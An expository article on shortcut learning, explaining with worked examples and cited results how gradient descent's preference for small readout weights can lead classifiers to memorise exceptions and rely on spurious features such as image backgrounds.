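# Minimum-norm bias and shortcut learning: how a preference for small readout weights can favour a spurious feature

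## Shortcuts, memorised examples and readout weights

Shortcut learning is the tendency of a machine-learning model to base its answers on something that merely accompanies the right answer in the training data. In the usual example, a model has to sort photographs into waterbirds and landbirds, and its training photographs show most waterbirds over water and most landbirds in woodland. The model can then label nearly all of these photographs correctly using only the background, but this rule fails on the few gulls photographed among trees and the few landbirds photographed beside a lake.

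Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built such a dataset and named it Waterbirds. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted 95% of the waterbirds onto ocean or lake scenes and the rest onto forest. They reversed these proportions for landbirds. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. A classifier that used only the background would label about 95% of the training images correctly.

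The bird is the core feature in this task because it determines the label (waterbird or landbird) both in the training data and in deployment. The background is a spurious feature, which correlates with the label in the training data but does not determine it. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) formalises this distinction by splitting each input into two parts and comparing the distribution of each part, among examples with the same label, between training and test. A part is core if its distribution stays the same and spurious if it changes. Waterbirds have the same bills and feet in both sets, but the share of them in front of water falls from 95% in the training set to 50% in the test set, which Sagawa and colleagues balanced.

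Two labels and two backgrounds make four groups. The majority groups are the training examples on which the spurious feature agrees with the label (waterbirds on water, landbirds on land), and the minority groups are those on which it does not. Average error hides failures on the minority, so Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, score a model by its worst-group error, the highest test error in any group:

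worst-group error = max over groups g of P(wrong answer | example from g)

The pure background rule has an average error of about 5% on images with the training proportions, and a worst-group error of 100%. In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) note the same extreme in an abstract task on strings of plus and minus ones, where a predictor that copies the spurious coordinate gets every majority example right and every minority example wrong.

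### What counts as a shortcut

A shortcut is a decision rule that relies on a spurious feature. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) did much to popularise the term. It describes shortcuts as rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more demanding conditions. In the paper's toy experiment, a small network was trained to tell stars from moons. In the training images, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new images with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes appeared elsewhere. Shape, location or the number of white pixels alone would have been enough to classify the training images, so nothing in the data identified shape as the intended solution.

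An overfitted rule is right on the training images but wrong on new images from the same source, so an ordinary held-out test exposes it. A shortcut passes that test because the held-out images carry the same correlation. Geirhos and colleagues cite a pneumonia classifier that had learned to recognise particular hospital systems, for instance from a metal token on the X-ray scan. Pneumonia was more common at some hospitals, so the classifier predicted it reasonably well until it was given scans from new hospitals.

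Waterbirds doesn't quite fit the definition of a shortcut used by Geirhos and colleagues, which includes only rules that solve the training data. The background rule alone misclassifies one training image in twenty, so a model that relies on it must fit those exceptions in some other way to solve the training data.

Those exceptions are easy to confuse with label noise. If someone labels a mallard as a landbird, the label is wrong, and no sound rule about birds would reproduce it. A mallard in a forest is correctly labelled as a waterbird, and any rule based on the bird itself classifies it correctly. The background rule fits neither example. One dataset can contain both kinds. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) tests its method on a version of Waterbirds with corrected labels, where waterbirds in forests are as much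 a minority as before.

Whether a feature is a shortcut depends on whether its relation to the label holds in deployment, not on how simple it is. If all waterbirds and no landbirds had webbed feet, detecting webbed feet would be a very simple rule that worked against any background. Conversely, some of the shortcut features that Geirhos and colleagues list are fine high-frequency patterns that people can barely see. The training data alone cannot show whether a relation will hold in deployment. For example, counting white pixels will keep separating stars from moons as long as the stars are larger, but new images may not preserve that difference in size.

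### Representation, readout weights and kernels

A neural network turns a photograph into an answer in many steps, but the last step is easy to describe. Everything before it converts the input x into a list of numbers, the representation φ(x). The final layer multiplies each number by a readout weight and adds up the results:

f(x) = w·φ(x) = w₁φ₁(x) + w₂φ₂(x) + …

A positive sum means waterbird and a negative sum means landbird. Training sets the weights, usually by gradient descent, which makes many small adjustments that each reduce the error on the training examples.

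Take a representation with just two numbers. The bird feature is +1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird; the background feature is +1 for water and −1 for land. The training set has three photographs:

- a waterbird on water, with representation (1, 1) and label +1
- a landbird on land, with representation (−1, −1) and label −1
- a waterbird on land, with representation (1, −1) and label +1

Readout weights of (1, 0), which use only the bird, give outputs of 1, −1 and 1, all correct. Weights of (0, 1), which use only the background, give 1, −1 and −1, which misclassifies the waterbird on land. With these two features, a readout must put more weight on the bird than on the background to fit all three photographs.

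If the representation stays fixed and only the readout weights train, the same model has a second description in terms of similarities. The kernel K(x, x′) = φ(x)·φ(x′) measures how alike two inputs are. In the example it is 2 for photographs that agree on both features, 0 for those that agree on one and −2 for those that agree on neither. As Lippl and Stachenfeld (2024), in *When Does Compositional Structure Yield Compositional Generalization?*, set out, the output of a readout that gradient descent has trained from zero is a weighted sum of similarities to the training examples:

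f(x) = a₁K(x, x₁) + a₂K(x, x₂) + … + aₙK(x, xₙ)

Here the coefficients are ¼ for the waterbird on water, −¼ for the landbird on land and ½ for the waterbird on land. A landbird on water, a combination absent from training, has a similarity of 0 to both the waterbird on water and the landbird on land, and −2 to the waterbird on land. The output is ½ × (−2) = −1, which is correct.

A model with a fixed representation and trained readout weights is a kernel model. Its behaviour depends on the representation only through the similarities between examples, which makes exact calculation possible. Very wide networks, and networks that start from large weights, behave approximately like kernel models. Other networks change their representation substantially during training, so the kernel description is only a guide to their behaviour.

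### Margins

The margin on an example is its true label, +1 or −1, times the model's output, so a correct answer has a positive margin. Doubling every weight doubles every margin without changing any answer, so a margin's size is meaningful only on a fixed scale, usually set by making the training margins 1. The generalisation margin is the same product for a held-out input. A value of 1 means the model separates the new input as clearly as its training examples, 0 means its output favours neither label, and a negative value means its answer is wrong.

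A generalisation margin of 0.5 still gives the right answer, so the smaller margin does not reduce accuracy on clean inputs, but it can cause more errors when inputs vary, as real ones do. Suppose the readout puts a weight of 0.75 on the bird and 0.25 on the background. For a new waterbird on land, the output is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. If branches hide part of the bird and the bird feature drops from 1 to 0.3, the output becomes 0.225 − 0.25 = −0.025, and the model answers "landbird". A readout that used only the bird would output 0.3 and still be right. If the bird feature is normally distributed around 1 with a standard deviation of 0.5, the bird-only readout errs on about 2% of waterbirds on land, and the mixed readout errs on about 9%.

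### Fitting an example by memorising it

The mixed readout has a defect that training would not leave alone: its margin on the training photograph of a waterbird on land is also only 0.5. One way to repair this is to move weight back to the bird. The other is to memorise the photograph, that is, to fit it through features that respond to that example alone. Add a third feature to the representation, with the value 1 for this one photograph (for a particular tangle of twigs, say) and 0 for every other image. The only similarity that changes is that of the photograph to itself, which rises from 2 to 3. Many more readouts now fit all three training photographs with a margin of exactly 1:

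| Weight on bird | Weight on background | Weight on the memorising feature | Training margins | Generalisation margin, new waterbird on land |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1, 1, 1 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1, 1, 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 1, 1, 1 | −1 |

The last row is the pure background rule plus one memorised exception. It has zero training error but misclassifies every new waterbird on land, because the twigs do not appear again.

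Inputs such as photographs naturally contain many details specific to one example, and a model can memorise the example by putting weight on them. In the linear model that Sagawa and colleagues analysed in 2020, each input consists of a core feature, a spurious feature and a large number N of random noise values. When N is far larger than the number of training examples, the noise vectors of any two examples are nearly orthogonal (their dot product is close to zero). Adding weight along one example's noise vector therefore changes the output for that example but barely affects the others. The researchers count an example as memorised when the coefficient on its noise vector exceeds a fixed threshold.

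Neural networks can have enough capacity to memorise their entire training set. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) replaced the labels of CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes, with random ones. An image network with about 1.6 million weights still reached 100% accuracy on the training set, but scored 9.78% on test images, which is chance level for ten classes. Because the random labels followed no rule, the network could only have memorised them. A model large enough to fit every training example exactly is called overparameterised, and for such a model zero training error is no evidence that it has found the right rule.

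In *The Pitfalls of Memorization*, Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024) isolated the effect in a simulation. The spurious feature agreed with the label in 90% of the training examples, and they scaled it up so that the model would learn it sooner than the core feature. Without example-specific noise, the model first followed the spurious feature, then shifted to the core feature to fit the minority examples. With the noise, the model used it to fit the minority examples and never shifted to the core feature. Its training loss went to zero, but it failed on held-out minority examples. Bayat and colleagues liken this to Ptolemy's astronomy, which kept the Earth at the centre and added epicycles to account for the planets' backward motions.

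In a large network, no single feature is marked as memorised, so researchers often use a behavioural test from Feldman's *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019). In the version *Anatomy of a failure* (2026) uses, an example's score is the probability that the model predicts its label correctly after training with the example, minus the same probability after training without it. A high score means that the model did not learn this answer from the rest of the data. The score does not show how the network stores the answer. *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) found no correlation between these scores and a more direct measure of memorisation, the accuracy with which a network can reproduce random labels attached to its training images.

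*Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (You, Dai and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence about where a network stores memorised examples. Switching off up to three channels of a network trained on Waterbirds changed training accuracy by as much as 12 percentage points on the minority groups and by at most about 2 on the majority groups, while test accuracy on the minority groups stayed fairly stable. This would be expected if a few channels held memorised examples. But the network had fitted only 48% of its training landbirds on water, so it was some way from zero training error.

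All four readouts in the table fit the three photographs equally well, but only the first ignores the background. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, stress that for any dataset, countless classifiers fit the data perfectly but disagree on unseen inputs. Something other than fit must therefore determine which one training produces. Zhang and colleagues observed that, for linear models, gradient descent favours the solution with small weights, but Sterkenburg and colleagues point out that no theorem connects the low norm of an individual model to good generalisation.

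## Why gradient descent prefers small readout weights

For a linear readout on a fixed representation, the preference for small weights follows from how gradient descent updates them. The proof is short and also shows which features this preference favours.

### The proof for squared loss

Suppose training minimises the squared loss, which is half the sum of (yᵢ − w·φ(xᵢ))² over the n training examples. Write rᵢ = yᵢ − w·φ(xᵢ) for the current error on example i. One step of gradient descent with learning rate η is then

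w ← w + η(r₁φ(x₁) + … + rₙφ(xₙ))

The step adds a multiple of each training representation and nothing else. If the weights start at zero, they are therefore a combination of the training representations at every later point in training:

w = a₁φ(x₁) + … + aₙφ(xₙ)

Here aᵢ is η times the sum of the errors on example i so far. The output, which is the dot product of w with φ(x), can therefore be written in the kernel form from the previous section, as a sum of similarities weighted by the aᵢ.

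Now suppose the representation is rich enough for an exact fit. With a small enough learning rate the errors shrink to zero, and the weights converge to a solution w* that fits every example. Let v be any other readout that fits them all, and let d = v − w*. Both readouts give the same output on each training example, so d·φ(xᵢ) = 0 for every i. Since w* is a sum of multiples of these φ(xᵢ), it follows that d·w* = 0. The two vectors are at right angles, and Pythagoras' theorem gives

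|v|² = |w*|² + |d|²

Every other solution has a larger sum of squared weights than w*, so w* is the minimum-norm solution. In kernel form, its squared norm is a₁y₁ + … + aₙyₙ.

The solution depends on the starting point, because if the initial weights have a component at right angles to all the training representations, no update ever changes it. *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Lyu and Li, 2019) cites the general result that, on linear least-squares problems, gradient methods converge to the solution closest to where they started.

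The proof doesn't cover new inputs, so the smallest solution may not be the right one for them. The four readouts that fit the three bird photographs have squared norms of 1, 0.875, 1.5 and 5, and the one with the smallest norm, 0.875, puts some weight on the background.

Ridge regression minimises the squared error plus an explicit penalty, λ|w|². Its coefficients solve the same equations as before, with λ added to each example's similarity to itself. Cheng and Lippl (2026), in *A mathematical theory of balancing relational generalization and memorization*, use ridge regression as their model of neural network learning and note that it converges to the minimum-norm solution as the penalty vanishes. Gradient descent from zero therefore reaches the same solution as ridge regression with an infinitesimal penalty. A larger penalty makes the weights smaller but leaves some training error.

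### Logistic loss and the max-margin classifier

Classifiers usually train on the logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−m)), where m is the margin. This loss keeps falling as the margin grows but never reaches zero. On data that a linear readout can separate, the weights therefore grow without bound and never reach a final w* that could have minimum norm. However, the predicted class depends only on the direction of the weights, and that direction converges.

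Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that after t steps the weights have the form

w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t)

where ŵ has the smallest squared norm of all readouts with training margins of at least 1, and ρ(t) grows so slowly that its share of the total vanishes. The vector ŵ points in the direction of the max-margin classifier, which for weights of fixed length has the largest possible smallest margin. The result holds for any starting point, provided the learning rate is small enough.

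Gradient descent prefers small readout weights because of the tail of the loss. At large margins, an example with margin m contributes to the gradient roughly in proportion to e^(−m), so an example with a margin of 10 contributes about 150 times as much as one with a margin of 15. Late in training, almost all of each update therefore comes from the examples with the smallest margins, known as support vectors. The weights become a combination of these examples' representations, with coefficients that all push towards the correct label. These conditions define the max-margin solution.

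Squared loss with labels of +1 and −1 forces every training margin to equal 1, whereas the max-margin classifier lets easy examples have larger margins. The two give the same direction whenever each coefficient aᵢ in the minimum-norm solution is zero or has the same sign as the label of example i. This is often true in small symmetric tasks, and one calculation then covers both losses.

Convergence is very slow. For almost all datasets, the loss shrinks as 1/t, but the distance between the current direction and the max-margin direction shrinks only in proportion to 1/log t. At that rate, the distance left after a thousand steps takes a million steps in total to halve. Soudry and colleagues use this to explain why a classifier can keep improving long after its training error has reached zero. It also means that a real training run may stop well short of the limit, so the max-margin classifier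 is a better guide to the direction in which the weights drift than to their exact values. As with squared loss, there is an equivalent penalty: Soudry and colleagues discuss an earlier result by Rosset and colleagues, which shows that logistic loss with a vanishing penalty on the squared weights leads to the same max-margin direction.

### The cost of shared and example-specific features

The squared norm needed to fit the training data depends on how many examples can use the same feature. Suppose one example has a target of 1 and two active features. One feature, such as the bird's shape, is shared with other examples, and the other is active only for this example. We define a feature's strength as the square of its value, which is also the amount it adds to the example's similarity to itself. The shared feature has strength s and the example-specific one has strength c, so their values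 are √s and √c.

If the shared feature supplies a part p of the output, its weight must be p/√s, and the other weight must be (1 − p)/√c. The squared norm is

p²/s + (1 − p)²/c

This is smallest at p = s/(s + c), where it equals 1/(s + c), so the two features contribute to the output in the ratio s:c. Because the weights are squared, two moderate weights give a smaller total than one large one, and the minimum-norm solution therefore uses every available feature to some extent. With s = 0.4 and c = 0.2, the shared feature supplies two thirds of the output and memorisation supplies the remaining third, although either could have fitted the example alone.

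Now let k examples have the same label and the same shared feature. They need only one weight on the shared feature between them, but each still needs its own weight for the part it memorises. The total becomes p²/s + k(1 − p)²/c, and its minimum is

1/(s + c/k)

For two related examples with the same strengths as before, this comes to 1/(0.4 + 0.1) = 2.0. Two unrelated examples would contribute 1/0.6 each, or 3.33 together. The kernel form also gives 2.0 for the related pair. Each example has a similarity of 0.6 to itself and 0.4 to the other, so coefficients of 1 fit both examples and sum to 2.

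The second related example adds only 0.33 to the squared norm of the weights, compared with 1.67 for the first. Fitting a hundred related examples takes a squared norm of 2.49, compared with 167 for a hundred unrelated ones. The share of each example's output that comes from memorised details also shrinks, from a third with one example to a fifth with two and about half a per cent with a hundred, but it never reaches zero. A new example with the shared feature lacks the memorised details, so after training on two examples its output would be 0.8 instead of 1. Lippl and Stachenfeld call this shortfall a memorisation leak and trace it to the same tendency of a minimal norm to distribute the weights.

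The size of c depends on the network. Cheng and Lippl study inputs made of two items, represented by a single hidden layer of random units. Once they remove the similarity that all inputs share, features specific to the pair typically account for between 0 and 0.3 of an input's similarity to itself, and for about 0.15 with the common ReLU units, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. A model with a share of 0 cannot memorise an exception, while one with a share of 1 is a look-up table that can learn any training set but does not generalise.

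These formulas apply whether the shared feature is core or spurious. Suppose the two examples are waterbirds photographed over water, and the background also has a strength of 0.4. The minimum-norm fit then uses the bird and the background equally, with each supplying 44% of the output and memorised details the other 11%. Using the background reduces the squared norm of the readout weights from 2.0 to 1.11, so a readout that ignored it would need larger weights. On a new waterbird over land, where the background feature has the opposite sign, the contributions of the bird and the background cancel and the output is zero.

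A training photograph of a waterbird on land counteracts the preference for the background, because the more weight the background gets, the larger the other weights must be to fit that photograph. The solution with the smallest weights usually puts some weight back on the bird and memorises the examples that still don't fit. Sagawa and colleagues describe the resulting preference in their overparameterised classifiers as a bias towards memorising fewer examples. This bias can favour a background that fits 95% of the data, because few examples are left to memorise.

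A feature's strength matters as much as its frequency. Doubling the value of the background feature multiplies its strength by four, so the readout relies on it four times as much as on the bird, even though the background is no more informative about the label. A minimum-norm solution is therefore sensible only if the features are sensibly scaled.

### When training changes the representation

All of this assumes a fixed representation. The representation stays approximately fixed in very wide networks and in those that start with large weights, because fitting the data changes each weight only slightly. The output is then approximately linear in the weight changes, so the kernel results apply to those changes. Researchers call this the kernel regime, or lazy training. Networks whose hidden features change substantially are in the feature-learning regime.

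Lyu and Li show that a form of margin maximisation also holds for homogeneous networks, in which multiplying all the weights by a positive factor z multiplies the output by z^L for some fixed L. A ReLU network without bias terms has this property, with L equal to the number of layers. The normalised margin is the smallest training margin divided by |θ|^L, where θ contains every weight in the network. Once the loss is low enough to guarantee that every training example is classified correctly, a smoothed version of this margin never decreases. Any direction in which the weights settle satisfies the first-order conditions for minimising |θ| while giving every example a margin of at least 1.

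This guarantee is weaker than the one for the linear case because the problem is no longer convex. A point can satisfy the first-order conditions without having the smallest norm, and different starting points can lead to different solutions. Convergence is slow here too. When Lyu and Li trained convolutional networks on MNIST's handwritten digits at a constant learning rate, the normalised margin was still rising slowly after thousands of epochs.

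Training also keeps a different quantity small, one that includes the weights that build the features. In a two-layer network, a hidden unit with incoming weights b and outgoing weight a contributes in proportion to a|b|. For a given contribution, the sum of squared weights a² + |b|² is smallest when a and |b| are equal, where it is 2a|b|. This minimum is proportional to the contribution rather than to its square, so spreading the contribution over many weak features no longer reduces the total. If the shared and example-specific features each had their own hidden unit, the solution with the smallest total would put all the weight on the shared feature and memorise nothing.

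Chizat and Bach (2020), in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Wide Two-layer Neural Networks*, proved a version of this idea for infinitely wide networks. Training both layers leads to a max-margin classifier for the variation norm, which adds up the sizes of the units' contributions, whereas training only the output layer leads to the max-margin classifier of a fixed kernel. The difference is greatest when the label depends on only a few directions in a high-dimensional input. A network that trains both layers can then find a margin that does not shrink as irrelevant dimensions are added, which is not guaranteed for the kernel classifier. The theorem assumes that the initial units cover every direction, that training converges in direction, and that the units are smoother than ReLU, although experiments in the paper with ReLU networks agreed with it.

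Feature learning can therefore reduce the leak from memorisation, but it does not prevent shortcuts in general. A network can build a unit for water as easily as one for webbed feet, and the variation norm penalises both equally. However, a solution that uses a little of every feature no longer has a norm advantage over one that concentrates on a few.

### Other optimisers, other norms

Gradient descent keeps the sum of squared weights small, while optimisers that scale their steps differently keep other measures of size small. Sign descent uses only the sign of each gradient and changes every weight by the same amount. Adam, the default optimiser for much of deep learning, has a similar effect because it divides each weight's average gradient by the typical size of its recent gradients. Fan, Schmidt and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *Implicit bias of Normalized Steepest Descent in Multiclass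 Classification*, proved that on separable data both methods lead a linear classifier to the largest margin relative to its largest absolute weight, rather than to its sum of squares.

The table gives the part of the output that the shared feature supplies in the example above, with s = 0.4 and c = 0.2, if each feature has its own weight. The consequences for memorisation follow from these values.

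| Quantity kept small | 1 example | 2 examples | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of absolute weights | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Sum of squared weights (gradient descent) | 67% | 80% | 99.5% |
| Largest absolute weight (sign descent, full-batch Adam) | 59% | 59% | 59% |

If only the largest weight counts towards the norm, memorising a hundred examples needs no larger a norm than memorising one, so sharing a feature across examples no longer has an advantage. A strong feature also dominates less, because two features now contribute to the output in proportion to their values rather than their squared values. When the spurious feature has four times the core feature's strength, and so twice its value, reliance on it falls from 80% under gradient descent to 67%. When it has a quarter of the core feature's strength, reliance rises from 20% to 33%. These figures also depend on which features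 have their own weights, so the similarities between inputs don't determine the result as they would in a kernel model.

Adam's preference is fragile in practice. Implementations add a small stability constant to the denominator. In the experiments of Fan and colleagues, the weights first approached the solution for the largest-weight norm, then drifted towards the one for the sum of squares once the gradients became small relative to the constant. With typical constants, this drift begins only after unrealistically long training. Batch size affects the preference much sooner. In *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data*, Baek, Song and Yun (2025) constructed datasets on which Adam provably reaches the ordinary max-margin classifier when it processes one example at a time, although full-batch Adam does not. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which uses a few examples per step,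 and Signum, a version of sign descent with momentum, keep their preferences at any batch size.

Muon, a newer optimiser used to train large language models such as DeepSeek-V4, treats each layer's weights as a matrix. In its ideal form, it sets all the non-zero singular values of the update (its strengths along separate directions) to 1. This keeps the spectral norm of the weights, their largest singular value, small. In *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks*, Gronich and Vardi (2026) extended the results for Adam and Muon from linear classifiers to multi-layer networks with smooth units. They assume exact versions of the algorithms, a decaying learning rate and weights that converge in direction. Like Lyu and Li, they establish only first-order conditions.

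Exact Muon is too slow for large matrices, so implementations approximate it by applying a polynomial a few times. Wu, Mansouri and Zhu (2026), in *From Spectral to Frobenius*, proved that on separable data this practical version ends in the same direction as gradient descent, unlike exact Muon. Practical Muon first divides the gradient by the gradient's norm plus a small constant, 10⁻⁷ by default. As training proceeds, the gradient becomes much smaller than the constant, so the result of the division approaches zero. Near zero the polynomial is almost a straight line, so the update is approximately the gradient times a fixed number. Removing the constant does not restore the behaviour of exact Muon. With a single training example whose two entries are 2 and 1, gradient descent gives weights in the ratio 2:1 and exact Muon gives equal weights, but five rounds of the standard polynomial without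 the constant give the larger entry the smaller weight.

Wu and colleagues describe the final phase of training a linear classifier on the full dataset. A run that stops while its gradients are still well above the constant may never reach that phase, so experiments are a better guide to how the choice of optimiser affects a shortcut.

Adam has outperformed SGD in several tests of shortcut learning. In *The Rich and the Simple*, Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues (2025) used each optimiser to train a small network to separate handwritten zeros from ones and twos, with a red patch on every zero and a green patch on the rest. When they swapped the colours at test time, accuracy was 86% with Adam and 66.6% with SGD. Adam also had better worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and three other standard datasets. In another task, each image showed a digit above a photograph of a car or truck, and the digit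 agreed with the label in 95% of cases. Worst-group accuracy was 14% with Adam and below 1% with SGD, but rose to 85% and 71% after the researchers retrained only the readout on balanced data. Both networks had represented the vehicles fairly well, and most of the failure was in the readout weights.

The advantage can reverse. In *To Use or not to Use Muon*, Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026) trained networks on MNIST digits marked with a single pixel whose position revealed the label, then tested them on digits without the pixel. SGD reached a higher peak accuracy than Muon when the pixel was faint, but Muon did better when it was intense. They argue that SGD learns the strongest feature first, which helps if that feature is the digit and hurts if it is the pixel, while Muon learns both at once. The calculation with the largest-weight norm has the same crossover, although it describes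 the end of training and the experiment measured peak accuracy during training.

In a second experiment, on memorisation, Dragutinović and colleagues trained a linear network to translate four symbols from any of seven input formats to any of seven output formats, using only 14 of the 49 pairings. Both SGD and a simplified Muon fitted the training pairings perfectly. With SGD, the network learned a shared solution that also worked for the other 35, and its hidden layer used about four independent directions, as many as the task required. With the simplified Muon, it used many more directions and failed on most unseen pairings. This is what one would expect from a spectral norm, which extra directions do not increase as long as none exceeds the largest.

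## Partial exposure: a shortcut plus one memorised example

A task with three training examples is enough to show how a preference for small weights leads a model to memorise one example and rely partly on a spurious feature. *Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems* (Dasgupta, Grant and Griffiths, 2021) adapted the task from experiments on how people learn categories. Lippl and Stachenfeld later solved it exactly for kernel models.

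A learner sees three objects with invented names:

- a green diamond, which is a "dax"
- a purple diamond, which is a "fep"
- a purple circle, which is also a "fep"

The test object is a green circle. Colour, the relevant component of the input, explains all three names, so the green circle should be a dax, and people typically call it one. Shape is the irrelevant component, but the rule "diamonds are daxes, circles are feps" is right about the green diamond and the purple circle and wrong only about the purple diamond. A learner could follow this rule, memorise the purple diamond as an exception, and then call the green circle a fep.

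Dasgupta and colleagues named this design partial exposure because the learner has seen circles, but only purple ones. The three bird photographs described earlier have the same structure. Their missing combination is a landbird on water, and the background rule misclassifies only the waterbird on land.

To interpret the answers, Dasgupta and colleagues gave the same test to learners trained on two other sets of examples. In the zero-shot condition, the learner sees only the two diamonds, so shape never varies. In the cue-conflict condition, it sees only the green diamond and the purple circle, so colour and shape predict the name equally well and its answer shows which one it favours.

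They distinguish two kinds of learner. A rule-based learner looks for the fewest features that separate the categories. It settles on colour in both the zero-shot and partial exposure conditions, so it answers "dax" in both. An exemplar-based learner compares the test object with remembered examples on every feature. It also answers "dax" in the zero-shot condition, because the green circle shares its colour with the dax and nothing with the fep. In the partial exposure condition it is undecided, because the green circle shares one feature with the green diamond and one with the purple circle.

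The difference in accuracy between the two conditions therefore measures how much the purple circle disturbs the learner. The extra example does not help a learner that already follows the colour rule, since the rule classifies it correctly. Dasgupta and colleagues found that neural networks often did worse with it, and suggested that a kernel description might explain why.

### Salience

A kernel model's answer depends only on similarities between objects, and Lippl and Stachenfeld assume the simplest pattern these can have. Two objects have similarity κ₂ if they agree in both colour and shape, κ₁ if they agree in only one, and κ₀ if they agree in neither, regardless of which colours or shapes are involved. A very wide network with random weights preserves this pattern from layer to layer, so the analysis covers any such network with a trained readout.

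The three similarities can be divided into separate contributions. All objects share κ₀, whatever they look like. Agreeing in one component adds κ₁ − κ₀. Agreeing in both would add twice that amount if the components were represented independently, and anything beyond it, κ₂ − 2κ₁ + κ₀, must come from features that respond to the specific conjunction, such as "purple and diamond". The salience of a component is its share of the total after removing the part that all objects have in common:

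S = (κ₁ − κ₀)/(κ₂ − κ₀)

The salience of the conjunction is the remaining share, 1 − 2S. For example, similarities of 1.5, 0.9 and 0.5 give each component a salience of S = 0.4/1.0 = 0.4 and the conjunction a salience of 0.2. Lippl and Stachenfeld write S as S(1;2), the salience of one component in an input with two.

S ranges from 0, for a look-up table, to 0.5, for a representation without conjunction features, whose readout cannot memorise anything. Cheng and Lippl show that every representation with this similarity pattern is equivalent to one with a feature for each value of each component, a feature for each conjunction and a feature that is always active. Switching to this equivalent representation does not change the sum of squared weights. After rescaling so that κ₂ − κ₀ = 1, the component features have strength S and the conjunction features have strength 1 − 2S, where strength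 has the same meaning as it did above for shared and example-specific features.

S depends on the network. If the input has a separate unit for each colour and each shape, S is 0.5 at the input, and each random layer of ReLU units lowers it. The kernel formula that Lippl and Stachenfeld use for such layers gives about 0.43 after one hidden layer, 0.38 after two, 0.34 after three and 0.23 after eight. They prove that S approaches zero as depth increases. Greater depth therefore makes it easier for the readout to memorise, even when the layers beneath it are untrained.

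### When shape never varies

Take the two diamonds alone, the condition that Lippl and Stachenfeld call the invariance task. Let dax be +1 and fep be −1, and set κ₀ = 0 and κ₂ = 1, so that κ₁ = S. The two diamonds have similarity S because they share a shape. In kernel form, with one coefficient for each training example, fitting both exactly requires

a₁ + S·a₂ = 1 (green diamond)

S·a₁ + a₂ = −1 (purple diamond)

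The solution is a₁ = 1/(1 − S) and a₂ = −1/(1 − S). The green circle has similarity S to the green diamond and 0 to the purple one, so its output, and hence its generalisation margin, is

margin = S/(1 − S)

With S = 0.4 this is 0.667. The model has the right rule and answers correctly for every S above zero, but the margin is smaller than the training margin of 1.

Shape does not contribute to this loss, because the two examples have equal and opposite coefficients and their contributions to the "diamond" weight cancel. The whole shortfall comes from memorisation, through the weight on "green and diamond", a feature that a green circle lacks. With strengths of S for "green" and 1 − 2S for "green and diamond", the green feature supplies S/(1 − S) of the output for the green diamond, and only that part carries over to a green circle.

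The calculation does not depend on κ₀ either. Because the coefficients add up to zero, a similarity that all objects share cancels out of every output.

### Adding the purple circle

The purple circle has similarity S to the purple diamond, with which it shares a colour, and 0 to the green diamond. There are now three equations:

a₁ + S·a₂ = 1 (green diamond)

S·a₁ + a₂ + S·a₃ = −1 (purple diamond)

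S·a₂ + a₃ = −1 (purple circle)

The first and third give a₁ = 1 − S·a₂ and a₃ = −1 − S·a₂. Substituting these into the second, the terms S and −S cancel, leaving a₂(1 − 2S²) = −1. Therefore

a₂ = −1/(1 − 2S²)

a₁ = 1 + S/(1 − 2S²)

a₃ = −1 + S/(1 − 2S²)

The green circle has similarity S to the green diamond, S to the purple circle and 0 to the purple diamond. Its output is S(a₁ + a₃), which gives

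margin = 2S²/(1 − 2S²)

This is Lippl and Stachenfeld's result, but their appendix contains two inconsistencies. The label depends on the first component in the prose but on the second in the derivation. The derivation also gives the condition κ₁ = 1, where the prose sets κ₂, the similarity between identical inputs, to 1. This misprint doesn't affect the formula, because with κ₀ = 0 the margin depends only on the ratio of κ₁ to κ₂.

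For S below 0.5, each coefficient has the same sign as its example's label. By the condition given earlier, the minimum-norm solution is then also the max-margin classifier, so the result holds for logistic loss as well as squared loss.

| Salience of each component, S | Salience of the conjunction | Margin, invariance | Margin, partial exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.667 | 0.471 |
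| 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.429 | 0.220 |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.087 |

An extra training example that agrees with the correct rule has reduced the model's margin for that rule. At S = 0.4, the memorisation leak lowers the margin from 1 to 0.667, and this leak is present even when no shortcut is available. What Lippl and Stachenfeld call shortcut bias lowers the margin further, to 0.471, because shape now correlates with the label. Both effects vanish at S = 0.5, where the model cannot memorise, and both matter more as S falls. At S = 0.2, shortcut bias removes about two thirds of the margin left by the leak.

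With one hidden layer of ReLU units, the two formulas give margins of 0.74 and 0.57. A shallow network should therefore be correct on clean inputs but less tolerant of noise.

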